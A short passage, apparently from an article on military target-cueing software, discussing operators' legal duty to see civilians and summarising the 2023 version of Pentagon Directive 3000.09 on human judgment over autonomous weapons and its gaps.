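An honest failure to see someone is not necessarily a violation, because the law judges people by what was practicable in the circumstances. But the law also applies to the people who plan attacks and choose how to carry them out. If tests had shown that boxes make operators miss civilians, commanders would find it harder to argue that a ten-second look without boxes was infeasible, at least for a parked vehicle that posed no immediate threat.

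The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that cue possible targets to an operator, who then chooses among them. The directive also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. However, it sets no limit on how many unmarked people operators may miss, and it may not cover separate software that only helps analysts find targets.
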